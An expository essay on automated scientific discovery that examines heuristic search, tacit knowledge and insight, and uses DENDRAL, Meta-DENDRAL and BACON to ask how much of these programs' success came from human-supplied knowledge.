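# Explicit knowledge and tacit insight in automated discovery

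## Knowledge, tacit skill and insight in a searching program

Automated discovery is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that find things nobody gave them, such as the structure of an unknown molecule, a law behind a table of measurements, a mathematical concept, a strategy for a game or a proof. Work on it goes back to the 1960s, when chemists and computer scientists at Stanford University built DENDRAL to identify organic molecules, and continues in 2026 with language models that write mathematics. Nearly all of these programs search by producing candidates, checking them and keeping the good ones. Researchers have disagreed for sixty years about what makes such a search succeed. Some credit knowledge that people wrote down and gave to the program. Others credit the kind of judgement that experts have but can't put into words, which a machine would have to pick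 up through practice. Still others talk of insight, a word with at least three meanings in this literature.

### Discovery as search

A searching program needs a generator that produces candidates, a test of whether a candidate is any good, and a rule for what to try next. The search space is the set of all candidates the generator could produce. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found artificial intelligence, thought that human scientists work the same way. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) grouped them with chess players choosing moves, physicians making diagnoses and architects designing houses. He argued that they all mostly do heuristic search, and that scientists do it in several spaces at once, including spaces of theories, experiments and instruments.

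A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search without guaranteeing success. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who built several discovery programs, describes heuristics as informal rules of judgement that steer a program toward plausible paths and away from implausible ones. He also calls them "compiled hindsight", meaning that each one condenses what somebody learned from earlier attempts.

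The arithmetic shows why a program needs them. If it assembles a molecule in eight steps and can attach any of ten fragments at each step, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences. If it ranks the ten options at every step and keeps only the best three, 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences remain, about one in 15,000. Computer scientists call this pruning. The ranking also takes computation, since the program must score ten options at each of the 3,280 points where it branches, but 32,800 scorings are far less work than examining 100 million sequences.

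Pruning can also discard a good sequence over a long search, even when the rules of thumb behind it are reliable at each step. Suppose exactly one sequence is worth having, and at each of the eight steps the right fragment has a 90 per cent chance of making the top three, independently of the other steps. The good sequence then survives all eight steps with a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. At 99 per cent a step, the probability rises to 92 per cent.

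A program that kept three options *at random* would also end up with 6,561 sequences, but its chance of having kept the good one would be 0.3⁸, about one in 15,000. The loss in coverage would exactly cancel the saving in work. Knowledge improves the hit rate, which is the share of new candidates that are worth keeping. It is one in 6,561 if the ranking is right, compared with one in a hundred million for blind search.

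A chemist may have written the ranking as a rule, such as "never put these two fragments side by side, because the bond between them is unstable". Or the program may have fitted a numerical score to thousands of earlier molecules, and a chemist could not interpret any line of that score. Both methods could leave the same 6,561 sequences, so knowing that the search became 15,000 times smaller doesn't show which one was used.

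Knowledge can also be in the generator, where it is easy to overlook. *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* distinguishes a tester for a concept from a generator, which returns a new example of the concept each time it runs. To generate even numbers, one program could draw whole numbers at random and discard those that leave a remainder when divided by two. Another could draw any whole number and double it. The second program discards nothing and has no pruning rule, yet it contains the same knowledge of what an even number is.

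### Knowledge that its holder cannot tell

Explicit knowledge consists of facts and rules in a form that a person can read and a program can apply. The chemist's sentence about unstable bonds is an example. The standard account of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. A cyclist may even have a quite wrong theory of balance and still ride.

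Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the ride and *relies on* many small muscular acts, which she is aware of only through their combined effect. If she turns her full attention to those acts, she can no longer ride properly, just as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought that recognition works in the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the lists are useless to a student who hasn't learned to apply them at the bedside. Police in Britain helped witnesses assemble a suspect's face from a file of 550 features. The result was still only one clue among others, though the same witness might have recognized the man at a glance.

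Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that explicit inference replaces tacit knowing to that extent. But he held that such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together. He answered the objection that people do teach skills by saying that instructions leave a gap, which the pupil closes by his own effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell him.

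The experiments that Polanyi cites suggest that "cannot tell" covers different conditions. In one, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. Some subjects in a related experiment did work out what set off the shocks and then avoided them deliberately. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. The difference matters when a program's knowledge is to come from interviews with experts. An expert may be able to state a cue she has never noticed once someone helps her look for it, but no interview will bring out an action like the twitch, which she cannot feel.

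The best-known field study of tacit knowledge in science is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed the spread of a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser early in 1970. It was cheap and small, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't.

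Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories that succeeded learned the technique through visits, telephone calls and the movement of staff, and even then their first attempts often failed. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

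Collins's own evidence is mixed on whether laser-building can be put into words. Some scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article contains enough to show that its authors succeeded but never enough to let anyone else do it. Builders also didn't fully understand the device. One of the developers said he had four theories of how it worked, which contradicted each other, and an experienced visitor saw that another group's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which builders then thought insignificant. Secrecy and ignorance would both cause written instructions to fail even if every necessary fact could be written down. However, Collins reported in the 1985 restatement of the study that no scientist succeeded whose informant was a "middle man", someone who had not built the laser himself. If the only problem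 had been withheld facts, a well-informed go-between should sometimes have been enough.

The definition that Collins later adopted keeps the ambiguity. It counts as tacit any knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions (Collins, 2001). The difference matters to a programmer. Knowledge engineers can draw out knowledge that has not yet been set out by patiently interviewing experts, then code it by hand, but a program would have to acquire the kind that cannot be set out some other way, presumably through training.

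Collins also claimed, more radically, that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. In his example, anyone who solves an equation knows that the letter *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, on any day of the week and at any temperature. Someone who tried to list every such understanding would soon be listing every use of *x* ever made. If Collins is right, a rule in a program works only because programmers have already settled much that the rule leaves out.

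### Three meanings of insight

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, among them Wolfgang Köhler and Max Wertheimer, studied problems on which people make no progress for a while and then suddenly see the answer. They held that the solver restructures the problem. Ohlsson (1990), in *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry*, made this more exact by defining restructuring as a change in representation. For example, suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard and people try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. They can try arrangements for hours, but once they think about colour, they can see that no covering exists. Every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other.

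Restructuring can reduce the number of choices a search has to make, which pruning doesn't do. In the molecule example, suppose somebody notices that the target must be symmetrical, so the last four steps have to mirror the first four. Only four choices remain, and the space shrinks from 100,000,000 sequences to 10,000 without ranking any fragments. Applying the three-best rule then leaves 81.

Simon rejected the idea that insight is a special faculty. In a 1987 paper he called it synonymous with "the familiar process of recognition". His 1992 paper *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* argued this more fully for the closely related notion of intuition. An expert meets a cue, which gives access to something in memory, and the answer comes quickly, without any reasoning the expert can report. Simon pointed to chess masters who play many weaker opponents at once. They move by recognition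 alone, almost without looking ahead, and play only a little worse than they do in tournaments. A program can do the same with productions, statements of the form "if this condition holds, take this action".

Simon offered one of his own discoveries as an illustration. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. Simon saw that the formula 1/(*i*(*i*+1)) gives these fractions for *i* = 1, 2, 3. He rewrote it as a ratio of factorials, which reminded him of something in a table of integrals he owned. There he found the Beta function, a standard tool of probability theory, which helped point him to a random process that would generate such word counts. Each step looks like recognition by a man who knew some mathematics. But Simon was recalling the steps some thirty years later, he admitted that his recollections were sketchy,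 and the account supports his own theory. He also had evidence from programs such as BACON, which finds laws in tables of data.

Simon agrees with Polanyi that we recognise a friend without knowing which features we go by, which is Polanyi's favourite example. But Simon concludes that a program can do this with written productions, and if so, knowledge may be tacit for the expert and explicit in the machine. Restructuring is harder for him to explain. Someone who has never met a colouring argument has no stored pattern to recognise on the chessboard. Simon would reply that people also search among representations, which is consistent but leaves open how anyone searches them efficiently.

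The third meaning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence. In a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, he described insight as "abstract knowledge that lets humans fly through the search space" while explaining what he thought Lenat's program EURISKO, which revised its own heuristics, had lacked. In this sense insight is something a person has, unlike restructuring, which is an event, or recognition, which is a process. It also need not be tacit. The colour argument, for example, is abstract and rules out every possible arrangement of dominoes at once, and it can be stated in one sentence.

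None of these meanings depends on how discovery feels. Ormerod and Ross recommend that psychologists study the feeling of insight separately from the process that produces new discoveries. Researchers who study programs have little choice but to separate the two, because they can inspect only the process.

### Four tests

*Removal* means taking a part out of a program and measuring what the program can still do. Simon considered this one of the main attractions of computer models, because an experimenter can change a chosen component and see how performance changes. In the molecule example, a fair test replaces the ranking with a random choice of three, which keeps the number of candidates at 6,561 and changes only their quality. If the hits disappear, the ranking contained real information about chemistry. Removal won't show whether that information came from a chemist's rule or a fitted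 score. If performance doesn't drop, the experimenter should be careful, because another part may do the same job as the one removed, and any knowledge in the generator remains after everything labeled "heuristic" is deleted.

In a *transfer* test, the experimenter changes the domain and leaves the rest of the program alone. This test bears most directly on insight in Yudkowsky's sense, since abstract knowledge should apply in more than one domain. A rule about unstable bonds is useless in chess, for example, but the advice to look at extreme cases might help almost anywhere. Success is convincing only if nobody rebuilt the program for the new domain. Even then, somebody has to describe that domain in a form the program can use, and a skilful translator can put much of the answer into the description. Failure is ambiguous, because the knowledge may have been too narrow or the new representation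 may have turned every small change to a candidate into nonsense. Failure also does not prove that a program lacks what experts have, since human expertise can be narrow too. Polanyi's taxonomists needed many years to learn to classify insects, and nobody would expect them to diagnose patients.

A program with a fixed stock of knowledge should eventually use it up, and the test of *exhaustion* is to run the program until it stops making discoveries. The toy program stops after 6,561 sequences unless somebody supplies a new ranking or set of fragments. In *EURISKO*, Lenat used this kind of evidence when he asked why AM, his earlier program for inventing mathematical concepts, had ultimately failed. A falling hit rate is good evidence that a program isn't replenishing whatever made it succeed, but the rate could also fall because the domain is exhausted or because the test is too crude to recognise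 the value of later finds. If the hit rate hasn't fallen, the run may just have been too short.

The last test is to count the *human share*, everything that people supplied beforehand or selected afterwards. In 1983 Lenat proposed a similar way to classify learning programs, by their "degree of human guidance or forethought", on a scale from rote learning to independent theory formation. The science writer George Johnson, reporting EURISKO's victory in a war-game tournament, credited the program with discovering its own principles "with some help from its inventor", and the test measures how much help that was.

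Counting how many times each step halves the field gives a rough measure of its contribution. Singling out one sequence among 100,000,000 takes about 26.6 halvings. The three-best ranking, if it keeps the right sequence, accounts for 13.9 of them, and picking the winner from the remaining 6,561 accounts for the other 12.7. A chemist who reads through the output and picks the winner has therefore done nearly half of the narrowing. If she also wrote the ranking rule, the machine contributed little besides labour. Credit is harder to divide in real cases. Whoever chose the ten fragments may have mattered more than whoever wrote the rules, but this measure leaves out that choice because it starts only once the search space exists. The count also depends on records, and people seldom record the runs they discard.

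## DENDRAL: rules taken from chemists

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, was looking for a scientific task on which to study how people form hypotheses from data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested a problem from organic chemistry, working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. Lederberg had a practical use for such a program because NASA planned to look for life on Mars, where a mass spectrometer might find compounds that no library on Earth had catalogued. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), which Feigenbaum and Lederberg co-wrote, tells this history.

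A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a sample and breaks its molecules into charged fragments. A magnetic field sorts the fragments by mass, and the instrument records how abundant each mass is. The chemist must reason backwards from the fragments to the molecule. A molecule's formula gives the number of atoms of each element but not how they are joined, and molecules with the same formula but different arrangements are called isomers. The number of isomers grows very fast with the number of atoms. An alcohol or ether with four carbon atoms has 7 possible structures, one with ten has 989, and one with twenty has more than 11 million.

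### Plan, generate and test

DENDRAL is short for "dendritic algorithm", Lederberg's procedure for listing every way of joining a given set of atoms. It treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and gives each atom the number of bonds that its kind forms (its valence). The first version handled only molecules without rings. Mathematicians on the project later extended it to rings and proved that it lists every structure exactly once, so a chemist knows that any structure missing from the output was removed by a stated constraint.

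A second program, the planner, supplies constraints before generation starts. It contains rules that link patterns of peaks in the spectrum to pieces of a molecule. If a pattern is present, the planner adds the matching piece to a list of required fragments, each of which the generator treats as a single atom. Another list holds forbidden fragments, such as groupings too unstable to exist. Finally, the predictor program works out how each surviving candidate would break up in the spectrometer and compares the predicted spectrum with the real one.

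The planner can greatly narrow the generator's search, as it did for the compound 4-octanone. This compound is a chain of eight carbon atoms with an oxygen atom double-bonded to the fourth. Its formula, C₈H₁₆O, allows 698 structures without rings. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) reports that the generator produced only two of these after planning. The predictor rejected one, leaving 4-octanone.

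To identify 4-octanone, DENDRAL relied mainly on a rule for recognising ketones, the family it belongs to. A ketone tends to break on either side of its carbon–oxygen pair, which weighs 28 units and stays with the charged fragment. The rule therefore requires two peaks whose masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, since the sum counts the pair twice. 4-Octanone weighs 128 units, and its two fragments weigh 71 and 85, which add up to 156, or 128 plus 28. The rule also requires high peaks at the masses of the same fragments without the pair, which for 4-octanone are 43 and 57.

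At this point the molecule must have three carbons on one side of the pair and four on the other. The three carbons can form two different groups and the four carbons can form four different groups, so eight structures remain. A narrower rule covers ketones whose three-carbon group is unbranched. It requires high peaks at 71, 43 and 86, and a peak of any height at 58. It also fixes part of the other side. Only two structures satisfy this rule, which is the number the program generated.

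The same table lists eleven other ketones, and the right structure came first or tied for first every time. But these were known compounds, and the team had changed the rules after an earlier version rejected the right answer for two of them, so the table isn't a clean test on unseen molecules.

The largest problem in the 1971 paper was an amine (a compound built around a nitrogen atom) with twenty carbons and 14,715,813 possible structures. The mass spectrum alone left 1,284,792 of them. The team then added the number of methyl groups, which a second instrument, the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, can supply. Every branch of a carbon chain ends in a methyl group, so this count rules out heavily branched structures, and it left only one candidate. Part of DENDRAL's success with amines therefore came from better data. The program still needed rules to interpret the data, but no rule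 could have extracted the answer from the mass spectrum alone, and Feigenbaum and his co-authors thought that human experts could do no better.

### How the team came to credit knowledge

For amino acids, the team had tried a crude theory in which each breakable bond breaks, one at a time, and had discarded partial structures whose fragments didn't appear in the spectrum. This worked quite well. Threonine has 1,758 possible structures, of which 238 are chemically stable, and the program generated two and ranked the right one first. For leucine, it generated 288, and the right one tied for second place.

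The crude theory failed on more complicated families. The predictor already contained a better theory, so the team had the generator consult the predictor about each partial structure. This also failed, because the predictor was slow and its theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the generator built from the centre outwards. The program therefore could not use its knowledge of chemistry to rule out much until a structure was nearly complete.

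The planner solved this by applying chemistry before the search began. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that its specialised methods were up to 30,000 times faster on amines than the most general methods in the program. They connected this with their observation that people reason weakly outside their own specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in mass spectra as well. They also discuss the "big switch" hypothesis, in which a general problem solver would be a large collection of specialists and a switch that selects the right one.

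This approach went against the fashion of the 1960s, when many researchers hoped for general methods of reasoning, such as the General Problem Solver, a program that reduced the difference between a current state and a goal, or uniform procedures for proving theorems in logic. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, already attributed DENDRAL's power largely to its chemical knowledge. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, held more generally that an intelligent program performs well primarily because of specialist knowledge, and only secondarily because of its method of inference. He summarised this as "in the knowledge is the power", and he and Lenat later extended it into a general Knowledge Principle.

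The DENDRAL evidence supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Both methods behind the factor of 30,000 used chemical knowledge, since the slow one also relied on a theory of mass spectrometry. The 1971 paper describes the amine work as converting knowledge from "first principles" into "cookbook recipes", so much of the gain came from putting the same knowledge into a more specialised form. DENDRAL's developers didn't recommend relying on specialists alone, and thought the most important position on the switch might be the default, which called the general methods when no specialist was available. By their own account, DENDRAL performed like a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

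### Drawing the rules out of chemists

Lederberg used his own knowledge of chemistry to get a program running, then demonstrated it to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry at Stanford. Djerassi could see how crude it was, so the obvious next step was to ask him what he knew that the program lacked. Djerassi assigned chemists from his laboratory to help, and one of them, Alan Duffield, worked almost daily with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan.

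They began with simple families of molecules and moved on to harder ones. Duffield explained which fragments a family usually produced, and Buchanan, who was not a specialist in mass spectrometry, turned the explanation into rules. They then compared the results with real spectra. Lindsay and colleagues call the dialogue time-consuming and error-prone. They also report that chemists had never completely codified the knowledge about ketones, so writing it down was useful to chemistry too.

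Feigenbaum called this work knowledge engineering, which he had shortened from "epistemological engineering", a phrase used by the British researcher Donald Michie. Feigenbaum thought that much of what experts know is private because they cannot describe it, and wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". This resembles Polanyi's view, but Feigenbaum more optimistically concluded that a patient second person could uncover the private knowledge by working through many specific cases with the expert.

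His main example was PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. Engineers and a lung physiologist went through a hundred cases, adding rules and running the program again whenever it made a mistake. This exposed gaps and inconsistencies in what the physiologist had told them, which sometimes surprised him. They ended up with 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with an expert's between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how exact a match the team required. This is good evidence that experts can state far more than they first volunteer, but not that they can state everything, since a program can reproduce a diagnosis without reproducing all the judgement behind it.

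Some of the chemists' knowledge seems to have stayed outside DENDRAL. Once CONGEN, the interactive version of the generator, had produced a list short enough to read, a chemist could use whatever judgement "remains uncodified" to pick the likely structure. The team also gave the program the constraints that chemists had reported in about a dozen published papers. It often found other structures that fitted equally well, yet in all but one case later experiments confirmed the chemist's choice. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the chemists may have used constraints that they didn't report or that the program's language could not express. This would show a real limit on written rules only if the language could not express a constraint or the chemists themselves could not have stated it. An informal check of about a dozen papers can't distinguish either case from simple omission.

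Getting knowledge out of experts takes a long time, even when they can state it in principle. Encoding DENDRAL's knowledge took thousands of hours, although the list of its rules for reading spectra has only about fifty entries. Builders of expert systems, as programs of this type came to be called, named this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The time required seems to have varied a great deal. PUFF took less than 50 hours with the expert, partly because its engineers had learned from earlier projects and already had a program that could hold the rules.

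The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork in laboratories that built expert systems, and thought the engineers there had misunderstood the problem. *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), her account of the fieldwork, describes how they treated knowledge as a substance inside an expert's head that they had to extract. They relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and seldom watched experts at work, so they recorded what people believed they did rather than what they did. They also tended to leave out knowledge that belongs to a group or a workplace, such as whom to ask when a case is unclear. If Forsythe is right, faster interviewing would not remove the bottleneck, because even a long interview misses these things. Her criticism probably applies less strongly to DENDRAL, where chemists worked beside programmers for years and eventually took over much of the development.

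### Getting rules without an interview

The team tried two ways around the bottleneck. In the first, a person chose part of the established theory of mass spectrometry, and a program called the planning rule generator deduced the rules for a whole family of molecules. The program derived the amine rules from written theory in this way, whereas the ketone rules came from interviews. The amine rules gave DENDRAL its most striking reduction, from over 14 million structures to one.

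Meta-DENDRAL went further and derived rules from examples, which were molecules with known structures, together with their spectra. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) describes the strategy, in which the program would reason from data to plausible generalisations and then organise these into a theory.

In the later working version, the program first listed the ways each molecule might break and checked which would account for peaks in its spectrum. It then looked for what the breaking bonds had in common. It began with a very general description, in effect "a bond between any two atoms", and added details about the surrounding atoms as long as the evidence improved. A last stage merged overlapping rules and removed those with too many counterexamples. The finished rules had the same form as a chemist's, with a piece of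 molecular structure on the left and the resulting break on the right.

In 1976 the team published rules from Meta-DENDRAL in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. The rules covered ketoandrostanes, which are steroids with a skeleton of four fused rings and one or more carbon–oxygen double bonds. Chemists understood in general how steroids fragment, but nobody had published rules for these families. The new rules filled in a detail of a well-developed science and changed none of its concepts.

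People had also supplied much of the chemistry in advance. Meta-DENDRAL considered only the breaks allowed by what the team called the half-order theory. In the form that Lindsay and his co-authors describe, this theory forbids breaking double or triple bonds, breaking two bonds at the same carbon atom, breaking more than three bonds in all, and moving more than two hydrogen atoms between fragments. Each prohibition removes a large class of explanations that a program without chemistry would have to test. The rules could describe an atom only by its element, neighbours, hydrogen atoms and double bonds, which chemists already knew to be relevant. Meta-DENDRAL could use these features to discover where a ketoandrostane breaks, but it had no means of discovering that they were the right features to use.

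### Testing where the power came from

The published tables allow something close to a comparison of DENDRAL with and without its planning rules. For 4-octanone, the rules reduce the number of structures the generator passes to the slow predictor from 698 to two. A random choice of two would include the right structure only once in 349 attempts on average, so the rules contained real information. The predictor contributed little for 4-octanone and nothing for the amine, for which planning had already left a single candidate.

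Removing the exhaustive generator would have been more serious. The team briefly tried to do without it by adjusting a single candidate until its predicted spectrum matched the real one. This failed because a small change to a molecule can alter its spectrum drastically, so the mismatch didn't show what to change next. Lindsay and colleagues call the generator the central feature of the DENDRAL programs. Lederberg's insight into how to represent molecules was therefore as necessary as the chemists' rules, though the slogan about knowledge usually brings only the rules to mind.

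DENDRAL's planning techniques did not transfer even within chemistry. They were grossly inadequate when the team moved from ketones and ethers to amines, and the designers had to rebuild the planner. The generator could in principle have handled any problem whose solutions are graphs, but as of 1993 its developers knew of no use outside chemistry. The practice of keeping rules separate from the program that applies them did transfer. The team used it in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infectious diseases, and PUFF was MYCIN with the rules about infections replaced by rules about lungs. The program that applied the rules needed little change to work in the new field, but it could not diagnose anything until an expert had supplied the new rules.

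The idea of exhaustion is harder to apply to DENDRAL because the program solved one problem at a time. A run ended when the program had listed every structure the constraints allowed, and it carried nothing over to the next. It could do more only when someone gave it more rules or chose more theory from which to deduce them. Meta-DENDRAL could add rules of its own, but only for families of compounds whose spectra people had collected and in the vocabulary they had given it.

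People contributed a large share of DENDRAL's success. Singling out 4-octanone among 698 structures takes about 9.4 halvings. People wrote both the planning rules, which account for 8.4 of these, and the predictor, which accounts for the other one. They also invented the generator and, in CONGEN, often specified which large fragments the molecule contained. The machine contributed speed and completeness, which also mattered. The rules for amines, for example, were so complicated that Feigenbaum and colleagues thought a computer could apply them better than a chemist.

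## BACON: laws found in tables of data

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley began at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s. Unlike DENDRAL, which relied on what chemists knew, BACON had almost no knowledge of any science. It applied the same few rules for spotting patterns in numbers to data on planets, gases and electric circuits. It is named after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who hoped that a sound method would make discovery depend less on individual skill.

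Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, explain why so little knowledge might be enough. They distinguish strong methods, which experts tailor to a field they understand, from weak methods, which need little knowledge of a field and so apply almost anywhere. A strong method is nearly always better where one exists, but researchers in a new field can't have one because they are still looking for the knowledge it requires. Simon and his co-authors concluded that revolutionary science should involve much trial and error, like the work of a novice, while routine science resembles the work of an expert. If so, the kind of written expertise that made DENDRAL successful would be least available for the most important discoveries.

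### From a table to a law

Alai's *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* lists four rules that BACON.1 applies to two columns of numbers. If a term has the same value in every row, the program treats it as a constant. If two terms lie on a straight line, it treats that relation as constant. If one term rises as the other falls, it computes their product, and if both rise, it computes their ratio. It then adds each new product or ratio to the table as another column and applies the rules again.

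The team's best-known example is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, *P*. The table has three imaginary planets:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. Now *D*²/*P* rises while *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for every planet, and it stops. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law.

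The rules save fairly little work here. There are only 20 products and ratios of powers of *D* and *P* whose exponents add up to five or less. A program trying them in random order would reach *D*³/*P*² after about ten attempts on average, while BACON needs three.

Later versions handle more variables by holding all but two of them fixed. *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (Miller and Banerjee, 2025), which describes a rebuilt version of the program, shows how this works for the ideal gas law. With the temperature and the amount of gas fixed, volume falls as pressure rises, so the program finds that pressure times volume is constant. For one unit of gas, that constant is 283 at 10 degrees Celsius and would be 293 at 20 degrees. The program treats these constants as new data and finds that they lie on a straight line, temperature plus 273. Doubling the amount of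 gas doubles the constants, which completes the law.

BACON.4 could also introduce quantities that nobody had put in the table. Suppose an experimenter joins two blocks with a spring, stretches it and lets go. The ratio of the blocks' initial accelerations is the same however far the spring was stretched, but it differs from pair to pair. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter could record a separate ratio for every pair, or give each block one number, its mass, and calculate all the ratios from the masses. By their count, describing ten blocks then takes ten numbers instead of a hundred.

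Alai objects that this is hardly a theory, and compares it to saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The comparison is a little unfair, because an experimenter who has compared blocks X and Y, and then Y and Z, can use the masses to predict how X and Z will behave together, whereas the sleep-inducing power gives no new predictions. But Alai is right that the program has no account of what mass is or how it connects with anything else in physics.

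### Discovery without a special faculty

Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow collected this work in the 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*. Thagard remarked in his review of the book, *Computerized Creativity*, that they did not find creativity mysterious. They built on Simon's view that scientists mostly do heuristic search. If each part of a scientist's work is ordinary problem solving, the whole needs no special faculty of insight, even though it looks mysterious from outside. BACON was meant as evidence for one part, the step from measurements to a law. Bridewell (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, counts BACON among the earliest support for this view, when most academics thought that discovery needed a "divine spark" that only people have.

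A program can show that finding a law doesn't require insight, but not that people find laws without it, since a person and a program may reach the same formula by different routes. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) therefore gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods, without saying where the numbers came from or what they measured, and tape-recorded the subjects as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. The recordings suggested that the subjects had searched among possible formulas using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

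This is fairly good evidence that people can find the law by ordinary search, since without labels nobody could recognise a problem about planets. Most of the subjects failed, so the last step isn't trivial. But they all started from the same two columns of numbers as BACON, so the experiment can't show how anyone arrives at those columns.

Historical evidence on Kepler himself is harder to interpret. He worked with Tycho Brahe's observations for 17 years. By his own account, he thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a miscalculation, and returned to it on 15 May. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, argues that Kepler took proportions from mathematics and music and checked them against the observations, rather than working upwards from data, because he believed that God had ordered the universe by geometry and harmony. In 1599, for example, he calculated the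 planets' distances from musical intervals and got 4.745 for Jupiter, where his observational figure was 5.246. This description fits Kepler's other work well, but Heeffer goes too far in saying that it safely rules out induction from data in this case, because, as he also says, Kepler never explained how he found the law.

### Who prepared the table?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised the best-known objection to BACON. They argued that the hard part of discovery is deciding what to look at and how to describe it, which they called high-level perception, and that people had done this part before BACON started. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. The programmers, who knew the answer, gave BACON the two quantities that mattered and left out the rest. The three also thought that adding a separate module to prepare the data would not fix the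 model, because perception and reasoning constantly influence each other.

The team's own examples support much of this. Its members acknowledged that they had contrived the three imaginary planets to fit the law exactly. BACON.3 did use figures for the six real planets, and its distances agree closely with Kepler's. But instead of each planet's period, the team gave it the planet's angle as seen from the Sun, and the program calculated how fast that angle changes. The speed is 0.986 degrees a day for the Earth and 4.091 for Mercury. The cube of the distance times the square of this speed comes to about 0.971 for both. Astronomers observe the planets from a moving Earth, so to get these angles someone had to have already accepted that the planets go round the Sun and converted the observations. Heeffer found no such table in the book where Kepler announced the law.

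The law of refraction is a clearer case. When light enters water at an angle it bends, and the sine of the angle at which it arrives is a fixed multiple of the sine of the angle at which it continues. BACON.4 found the law by dividing one column by another, but both columns already contained sines. The program had no rule for trying trigonometric functions, so the team "simply told the system to examine the sines". The next version received lengths instead, but these were two sides of a right-angled triangle, and their ratio is the sine. Heeffer also noticed that BACON.4's table reverses the law, with the sines getting larger as light enters water. Three of the table's nine rows list a sine greater than 1, which is impossible for any angle, so those values could not have been measured.

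Heeffer then looked at the figures that scholars before Kepler had actually used, which came from Ptolemy in the second century. For light entering water at 10, 20 and 30 degrees from the perpendicular, Ptolemy gives 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees. The steps between these are 7.5 and 7 degrees, and each later step is half a degree smaller than the one before. If *i* is the angle of arrival and *r* the angle in the water, the formula *r* = 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*² fits all eight entries exactly. Real measurements would not fit so well, so Ptolemy or a later editor had apparently adjusted them to match an arithmetical pattern common in ancient astronomy.

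A program that assumed the table was accurate would have found the pattern used to adjust the numbers and missed the law of refraction. Kepler, who used a nearly identical table by the medieval scholar Witelo, saw from the even steps that Witelo had altered his observations. Finding the law therefore required deciding whether to trust the numbers, and BACON had no rule for that.

STAHL, another program by the same group, infers what substances consist of from descriptions of chemical reactions. Its results can depend on the theory already contained in those descriptions. Alai reports that when users described burning as eighteenth-century chemists did, with charcoal giving off a substance called phlogiston, STAHL inferred that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. When they described reactions in terms of oxygen, the same reasoning produced the modern answer.

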